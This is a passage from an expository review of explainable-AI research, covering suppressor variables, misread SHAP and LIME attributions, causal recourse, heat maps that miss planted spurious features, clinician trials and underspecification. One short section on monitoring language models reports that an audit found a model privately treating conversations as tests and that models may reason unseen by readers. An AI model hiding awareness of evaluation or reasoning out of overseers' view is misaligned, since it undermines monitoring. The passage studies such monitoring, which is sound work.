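Readable models carry the same risk, since a reader can follow the subtraction $x_1-x_2$ and still misunderstand why the model needs it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex strongly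 influences the prediction may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

### Tests built on suppressors

Wilming and colleagues turned the example into a benchmark. They proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images in which they knew which pixels met this condition. The label affected patches in the two left-hand corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label affected the two upper corners. They then trained linear classifiers and measured the chance that an explanation method would score a randomly chosen informative pixel above an uninformative one (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing).

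Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME scored only about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's predictions. The best methods came close to 1. The simplest of these, called the pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is $s$, which has a covariance of 1 with the first sensor and 0 with the second.

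*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature problem. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two features is correlated, and the nearest counterfactual always changes the suppressor as well as the informative feature. The usual check of faithfulness, which removes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, also assigns importance to the suppressor, because the model's accuracy depends on it.

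*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation method must meet the association condition to be useful for debugging, scientific discovery or choosing interventions. This seems too strong for debugging. An engineer needs to know that the model depends on the second sensor, because the model's predictions will fail if that sensor breaks. The condition also considers features one at a time. If the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, each toss is independent of the label, although the two together determine it.

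They argue more convincingly that an attribution score does not show how the model uses a feature. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. An auditor cannot tell which from the attribution alone.

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether heat maps show this distinction. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, as shown by a drop in their AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was unrelated to the species. They then applied five attribution methods to test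 images with and without the watermark, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had predicted the species during training explained at most 3%.

Some of this attribution may be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test images carried one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their output. But a developer looking for spurious features would have seen much the same heat map whether a network used the watermark to recognise dogs or the watermark merely disrupted its output.

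### When a model can answer questions about the data

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) defend using models to learn about the world, under stated conditions. They distinguish auditing a model from using it to study the phenomenon behind the data, two goals that researchers often confuse. Their argument for the second goal starts from statistical theory. If a model minimises squared error perfectly, its output for any input $x$ is the average outcome among all cases with those features, $E[Y\mid X=x]$. This average is a property of the data, even if no single weight inside the model means anything.

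Their running example is a researcher, Laura, who has trained a neural network on the records of Portuguese school pupils to predict their mathematics grades. She wants to know how these grades are related to grades in Portuguese. The method has five steps:

1. State the question formally. Here it is the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that a perfect predictor could answer it, given some knowledge of how the features are distributed.
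3. Define a calculation that gives the right answer for a perfect predictor and nearly the right answer for a good one. Laura averages the network's predictions over pupils who have the Portuguese grade in question.
4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Work out the uncertainty that comes from the imperfect model and from the limited data.

Laura's estimates are fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but very uncertain outside that range.

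The calculation in step 3 also handles the suppressor correctly. Among recordings where the second sensor reads −3, the first sensor reads −3 on average, so the model's average output is zero. The average output is also zero for any other reading of the second sensor, which correctly shows that this sensor carries no information about the condition by itself. A partial dependence plot, a common alternative, varies the first sensor without regard to the second and gives a line with a slope of −1. Wilming and colleagues likewise found that the methods that assigned the suppressor no importance all used the data's correlations.

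One limitation of the approach is that its uncertainty estimate assumes the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that if Laura could train models on many different samples of pupils, they would average out to the perfect predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption. It is especially doubtful for models trained with regularisation, because the penalty is designed to pull a model away from the closest fit to the training data.

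The other condition is that the question concerns associations. Pupils who do well in Portuguese may also do well in mathematics because of their parents' education. If so, extra Portuguese lessons would not raise their mathematics grades. Watson treated such inferences as causal, but Freiesleben and colleagues reply that they reveal only associations unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

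### Explanations as findings in business research

Many researchers draw conclusions about data from explanations without such precautions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Some, for example, took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

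To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of squared terms and interactions, with three levels of each. For every dataset they chose the most accurate model from several families and applied SHAP and LIME to it. They scored the explanations in two ways:

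- Direction: when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, do its attribution and the true outcome move the same way?
- Strength: how closely does the ranking of features by importance match the ranking in the true process, as measured by a rank correlation?

Both scores were high on average, and SHAP recovered direction better than LIME. But some datasets had much lower scores, with SHAP's worst score for strength and LIME's worst for direction both about 0.5. A direction score of 0.5 is no better than chance. If five features are ranked by strength, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that the first and third had swapped places, and so had the last two.

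More accurate models tended to have better explanations, but accuracy did not guarantee them. Correlation between features harmed explanations the most, because a model can use one correlated feature in place of another. Averaging the explanations of ten similarly accurate models improved SHAP's scores for direction but did not remove the bad cases. Strong disagreement among such models was a useful sign that an explanation might be wrong.

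Real data may well be harder than the simulations, where the outcome always depended on the recorded features, so no feature was a consequence of the outcome. In real data one can be, as when a high salary leads to an expensive flat. The strength test also assumed SHAP's and LIME's own definitions of importance, since it compared each method's results for the model with its results for the true process.

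Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival and then estimated the features' effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

### What people conclude from counterfactuals

People without technical training make similar mistakes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group saw only a list of nine factors, such as an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse flat. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told all of this and also saw a counterfactual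 for each factor, such as "the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant".

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. The group with counterfactuals gave clearly stronger recommendations than the other two, but did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors than the second group did. The counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, rather than what they thought was associated with a high salary. The effect was small overall, and it did not appear for having a degree or for working in the public or private sector, which people already believed to affect pay.

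In a second experiment with 271 people, half also read a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes higher salaries. People who saw counterfactuals with this note made weaker recommendations than those who saw them without it, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. A short warning can therefore help, at least when repeated before each question, as it was here. Salaries are a familiar subject, though, and Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as much influence where people know less.

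### Advice that changes only the score

Recourse is advice on how someone who has received an unfavourable decision can get a better one. Suppose a bank's model gives 2 points for every \$10,000 of income and 3 points for using a budgeting app, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 10 points. Using the app earns points because careful people tend both to use it and to repay their loans. An applicant who earns \$40,000 and does not use the app has 8 points. She could reach 10 by earning another \$10,000, but using the app would be much easier and would take her to 11.

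The app would get her the loan without making her any more careful with money. Among past customers, $P(\text{repays}\mid\text{app})$ was high, but installing the app doesn't raise her own chance of repaying, $P(\text{repays}\mid do(\text{app}))$. If she then can't repay, the advice has harmed her as well as the bank. And if many applicants install the app just to get a loan, it will stop predicting repayment and the model will become less accurate.

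Freiesleben argues that recourse should help people improve their real qualifications rather than game the predictor. He draws a parallel with adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, which he describes as counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the thing it is supposed to predict. Installing the app fits that description. An ordinary counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that brings the score up to 10. Improvement-focused recourse looks for an action $a$ that raises $P(\text{repays}\mid do(a))$ for this applicant, so it would recommend the higher income only if earning more makes her more likely to repay.

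Recourse requires causal knowledge that the model does not contain. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recourse in general requires complete knowledge of the causal relations between the variables, which observational data alone cannot provide. Karimi and colleagues also developed methods for cases where only some of those relations are known.

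## Do explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong feature?

Developers often use post-hoc explanations to look for spurious features. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In most such demonstrations, the researchers already knew about or suspected the feature, but an engineer who inherits a finished model has no such hint. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help her. They imagine an engineer who must judge a network before a hospital uses it to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, when the network in fact relies on a hospital tag in the images.

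### Networks with a planted flaw

The team trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. To make a network depend on the wrong feature, they added a signal to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty. The signal was a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

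They then checked that the network really used the signal. If $c$ is the class that carried the signal in training and $x$ is an image without it, the spurious score of a network $f$ is

$$P\bigl(f(x\text{ with signal})=c\ \big|\ f(x)\neq c\bigr)$$

Suppose a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

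The researchers tested three kinds of explanation on these networks. The first was heat maps from four attribution methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. The second, TCAV, measured how strongly each class depended on concepts such as the wrist or a finger joint. The third, influence functions, ranked the training images by their effect on the network's error for a given test image.

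For the heat maps, the team used SSIM to make several comparisons, including these:

- **Known signal:** the spurious network's map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the spurious network's map for a clean image, against a normal network's map for the same image. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map gives the flaw away.
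- **False alarm:** a normal network's map for an image with the signal, against the same ideal map. A high score is bad, because this network ignores the signal.

These are the scores for bone age, with the result for the blur taken from a longer version of the same paper (2022):

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
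| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

As a rule of thumb, the team counts a score of 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance and 0.5 to 0.7 as a moderate one. All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when the network used it, but nearly as much when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient's score was higher for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that used it (0.71). Clark and colleagues' heat maps had the same weakness with watermarks.

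The scores for clean images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of an unknown signal, but only Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps for the two networks. The other methods' maps differed a good deal. The engineer has only one network, so cannot make this comparison, and even with a second network to compare, two normal networks trained from different random parameters might also produce different maps.

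TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied examples of them. When it was given only the clinical concepts, its scores for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. It did not raise false alarms. The team also tried ACE, a variant that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segments picked out the tag in only 25% of examples and did not help detect the stripes or the blur.

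Influence functions worked if the test image carried the spurious signal. When the network relied on that signal, more of the top-ranked training images carried it too. The engineer would still have to pick such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. If she checked only whether those images belonged to the right class, she might be falsely reassured, because more of them did when the network relied on the signal.

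### Why a blur is harder to catch than a tag

Neither the heat maps nor TCAV reliably detected the blur, even when the team tested for it. One reason the heat maps were unreliable is that they show only where a network is sensitive. A tag sits in one small area outside the hand, so a bright patch there is easy to recognise as a problem. But a blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, spread over the whole background.

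A gradient map can be faint everywhere when a network relies on a feature spread across the whole image. Suppose a tag covers 900 pixels of a 299-by-299 image. If one network's score depends on the average brightness of those 900 pixels, and another's depends just as strongly on an average over all 89,401, each pixel has about a hundredth as much effect in the second network. Even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show whether the network was responding to the background's sharpness, its brightness or an object in it.

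Real models can depend on equally diffuse cues. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Features in a table are easier to question because they have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A doctor who sees this feature listed can tell that the model may fail if visiting habits change.

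Explanations may also contain information that people cannot see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using images of simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned to tell the two types apart from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, and was tested on the explanations of the remaining 60. With integrated gradients, it reached 99–100% accuracy on one set of shapes and 72–83% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the first set, it was almost as accurate for images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd in the explanation.

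Cardozo and colleagues also object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures have different units for different kinds of explanation, and no fixed score that identifies an explanation as useless. Both objections are fair, but Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 networks that were known to rely on the signal. A developer who could build those networks would already know what to look for, so the result shows that the information exists but doesn't show that anyone could use it to find an unexpected feature.

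### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, who rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or the predictions alone. The median ratings were:

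| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a bad model. Fifty-one participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject, so professional developers might do better.

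### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a larger trial with clinicians, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

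Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist, a trade publication. Two came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Half of the clinicians (226), chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

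Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased models, which was not a significant improvement. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The clinicians were accepting diagnoses that the model had wrongly suggested. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the faults in the maps obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

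However, a map that highlights bone does not show that age is involved. The clinician has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that density is a sign of age, and that age is distorting the prediction. She also sees only a few cases, so she is unlikely to notice a pattern across older patients. The trial was a web survey of clinicians who were younger than average, so the size of the effect could be different on a ward.

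Other studies give mixed evidence on whether explanations help people more than predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants generally became less accurate when they saw a heat map and improved again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

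*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports more favourable evidence. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched how good the system was. One of these mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

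### Two defences of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. People rely on human experts even though experts' stated reasons often differ from the process that led to their judgement. They claim explanations help clinicians predict how a model will behave, make more accurate diagnoses and justify their decisions. They accept that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious features.

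The best evidence that explanations improve accuracy is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps and AI predictions than with predictions alone. With the heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

This is compatible with Jabbour's result, which Hatherley and colleagues do not discuss. A lesion has a location, so a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether a lesion is there without trusting the model. If the map for a pneumonia prediction highlights bone, she has a reason for doubt but no help with the diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues therefore have a good case for tasks where the map highlights what the doctor is looking for, but a much weaker one for detecting a systematic bias.

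They suggest reducing over-reliance by making clinicians wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before seeing the AI's advice. They also suggest telling clinicians about a model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. A doctor who knew that a model predicted pneumonia too often in patients over 80 would not need a heat map to be careful, but someone would have to discover the bias first.

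*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for the use of explanations in science by researchers who have full access to the model. The argument rests on two principles. Under "mediated understanding", researchers use an explanation to form a hypothesis about the world, then test it with measurements and their knowledge of the field. Under "bounded factivity", an explanation may be approximate if its users recognise and state its limits.

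In the main example, Klein and colleagues used AI to analyse pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of their best model highlighted nerve structures and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell, rather than the beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also suggested that islets, the clusters in which these cells sit, were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers measured the distances and found that they were shorter, after allowing for age, sex, body-mass index and differences between groups of samples and staining methods.

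The finding rests on those measurements, so it would hold even if the heat maps were unfaithful. It is still an association, and does not show that fat cells damage islets. Oh admits that the framework relies mainly on this one case and sets no measurable limit on how approximate an explanation may be. Oh also argues that researchers can learn from a model's flaws once they identify them. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that researchers may miss some flaws, since a slight difference in staining between laboratories might never stand out on a map. Klein and colleagues could allow for staining because they had thought of it in advance.

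A developer can follow up a suspicious explanation in the same way, for example by adding a highlighted tag to clean X-rays and calculating the spurious score. If it was a false alarm, she loses only a little time. A clinician with one patient usually cannot run such an experiment, and a false alarm may lead him to reject good advice. The developer needs the explanation only to raise a suspicion, because she can then test it by experiment. But the explanations in these studies were worst at raising suspicions that nobody already had.

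### Monitoring language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they look for unwanted behaviour they did not think to test for. Natural language autoencoders are one attempt to solve it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. They train one to turn a piece of the model's internal activity into a text description, and the other to rebuild the activity from that text. Unlike TCAV, this method does not need a list of concepts.

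Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The method's training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not faithful or readable descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods.

Tools for reading out the concepts a model represents need similar care. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for doing this in a model's middle layers. Much of the improvement comes from discarding activity that gives poor readings and filtering out spurious words. They present the work as preliminary.

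Two leading laboratories have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind would concentrate on practical safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has made a similar change. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate what caused incidents in which its models misbehaved.

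Investigators can test a reading with further experiments, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. But a monitor that checks live conversations has to judge each case on the evidence available at the time, much as a clinician does. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

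## What is underspecification, and how much do equally accurate models differ?

Adebayo and colleagues planted the spurious signals that their networks relied on. In ordinary development, chance can determine whether a network relies on such a signal. If a developer trains a network twice, changing only its random starting values, the two resulting networks will usually have about the same held-out accuracy. But they may use different features, and one may fail at a new hospital where the other works.

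### Many models that fit equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar average loss on the training distribution. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between these models, so which one the developer gets depends on details that nobody meant to matter.

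Such models form a Rashomon set. If $R(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the training distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, the set is

$$\{f:\ R(f)\le \min_g R(g)+\varepsilon\}$$

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that this definition ignores data from other distributions. A large Rashomon set would be harmless if all its models made the same predictions wherever people used them. The paper therefore measures underspecification by the share of a model family that fits the training and validation data but gives conflicting predictions elsewhere.

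Suppose that two features, like the two thermometers in the ridge regression example, are always equal in the training data, $x_1=x_2$, and that the target equals the first, $y=x_1$. Every linear model whose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1 then fits perfectly, on held-out data as well as training data. Now let the features become independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the target still equals $x_1$. Since $1-w_1=w_2$, the mean squared error is

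$$E\big[(x_1-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]=w_2^2\,E\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big]=2w_2^2$$

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error in training | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1 in the new setting, so the last two models do worse than that. If the target had followed $x_2$ instead, weights of 0 and 1 would have been perfect, and the training data would have looked the same.

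### Structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the marks could improve predictions. But a network meant to help with diagnosis will be given photographs of lesions that no one has marked yet.

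The two-feature example becomes a structural failure if the second feature equals the target exactly in training and the first is a noisy measurement of the target, with an error variance of 0.1. Weights of 0 and 1 then fit the training data better than any others. If the second feature later becomes independent of the target, the model's error rises from 0 to 2. Weights of 1 and 0 would have an error of 0.1 in both settings, but choosing them would mean accepting a worse fit to the training data. When the problem is underspecification, a developer can avoid the spurious feature without worsening the fit, because a model that ignores it is already among the most accurate.

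The hospital tags on chest X-rays could cause either problem. If every film shows the lungs clearly enough to settle the diagnosis, the tag adds no information, and a network that uses only the lungs can be as accurate as any other. If some films are ambiguous, the most accurate network must use the tag, because pneumonia is four times as common on hospital A's films. D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many perception tasks the relevant features alone are enough to determine the label. The training data lack cases in which the relevant and spurious features point to different labels.

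Training the same model several times helps to distinguish structural failure from underspecification. A structural failure should appear in every run, whereas underspecification can make the runs differ. Disagreement between runs therefore suggests underspecification. Agreement is weaker evidence of a structural failure, because the training procedure may pick the same bad model from a large Rashomon set every time.

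### How training picks one model

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the two-feature example, the features are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Starting from 0 and 0, training ends at 0.5 and 0.5, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. From 0.6 and −0.4 it ends at 1 and 0, and from −0.5 and 0.5 it ends at 0 and 1, so the starting point alone determines whether the model stays accurate after the change.

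The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also affects which model results. Some optimisers for linear models adjust one weight at a time. Starting from zero, such an optimiser sets the first weight to 1 and stops, because no error remains. Which feature the model uses then depends on the order of the features in the table.

The weights that training finds also depend on the features' units. Suppose the second feature is measured in units that make its values three times as large, so that $x_2=3x_1$ in training. Each step of gradient descent now changes the second weight three times as much as the first. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.1 and 0.3, and 90% of every prediction comes from the second feature. If the features then become independent, the error is 1.62 instead of 0.5.

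Deep networks similarly tend to learn easily extracted features, such as colour or texture, early in training. Once these features predict the labels, little error remains to make the network learn anything harder. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and they call it shortcut learning when the easy feature is not the one people intended the network to use. D'Amour and colleagues credit Geirhos and colleagues with observing that many models can do well on held-out data while only some match the intended solution, and that seemingly arbitrary choices, such as which optimiser to use, favour some solutions over others.

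Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in natural settings. A network can label nearly all of them from the background and then mislabel a bird in a street. Making every network use shape instead would not work for every task, because colour is useful for recognising traffic signs. The right features depend on the task, and the training data don't identify them.

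### Epidemics and genes

D'Amour and colleagues began their experiments with models simple enough to analyse. In a standard model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and remain infectious for $D$ days on average. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and early case counts determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day is consistent with $\beta=0.6$ and $D=2.5$, and with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$. At the peak, about 6% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second.

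The team simulated such an epidemic and fitted the model to its early stages. The model could match the observed infections equally well yet predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as data on how the virus behaves in patients.

A related result comes from a mathematical analysis of very wide networks with random, untrained first layers. Two such networks with different first layers have the same held-out error, but a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple the error of either one while hardly affecting the other.

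Genetic risk scores are a real instance of the two-feature example. These linear models predict a trait from many genetic variants, some so correlated that they are hard to tell apart in the data. Developers usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between a score's accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. Variants chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones in the British group, but not in the other.

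### Fifty copies of an image classifier

For deep networks, the team retrained each model with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, by fine-tuning one pretrained network. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, and fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. Both groups then classified altered versions of the ImageNet test images, as well as ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

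| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed in accuracy about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered ones. These differences depended heavily on the type of change, though, and were small for changes in brightness and on the ObjectNet dataset.

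Part of any such spread is due to chance in which images are in the test set. To measure that part, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs. If a run's errors on different images were independent, the limited number of test images would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances gives a true spread of about $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.03$ points.

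Jordan then applied this correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on the original distribution and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Runs are therefore even more alike on familiar data than they seem, and they differ more under distribution shift. But a quarter of a point is small in practice, so not every shift reveals serious underspecification. The difference of 2.4 points on pixelated images is much larger than chance would explain, since luck with 50,000 test images could account for at most 0.2 points.

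### Medical models

The evidence from medical images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test set ($p=0.007$). Two of the networks gave similarly accurate probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. However, the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set.

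Ten networks for skin conditions gave even less certain results. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but smaller groups always produce noisier figures. To allow for this, the team shuffled the skin types at random and recalculated the spread. Only one of the four types, type IV, varied more than chance would easily explain ($p=0.03$, with 798 images). If the networks don't really differ, four independent tests would still give at least one value this low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

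The experiment with health records shows more directly that models used different features. The team trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs, on the records of 703,782 patients in the United States to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. The team then altered the test records by moving every entry to a different time of day and removing all blood tests outside a basic set of seven. The timing of entries and the choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, since staff take most samples in the morning and order extra tests for patients who worry them.

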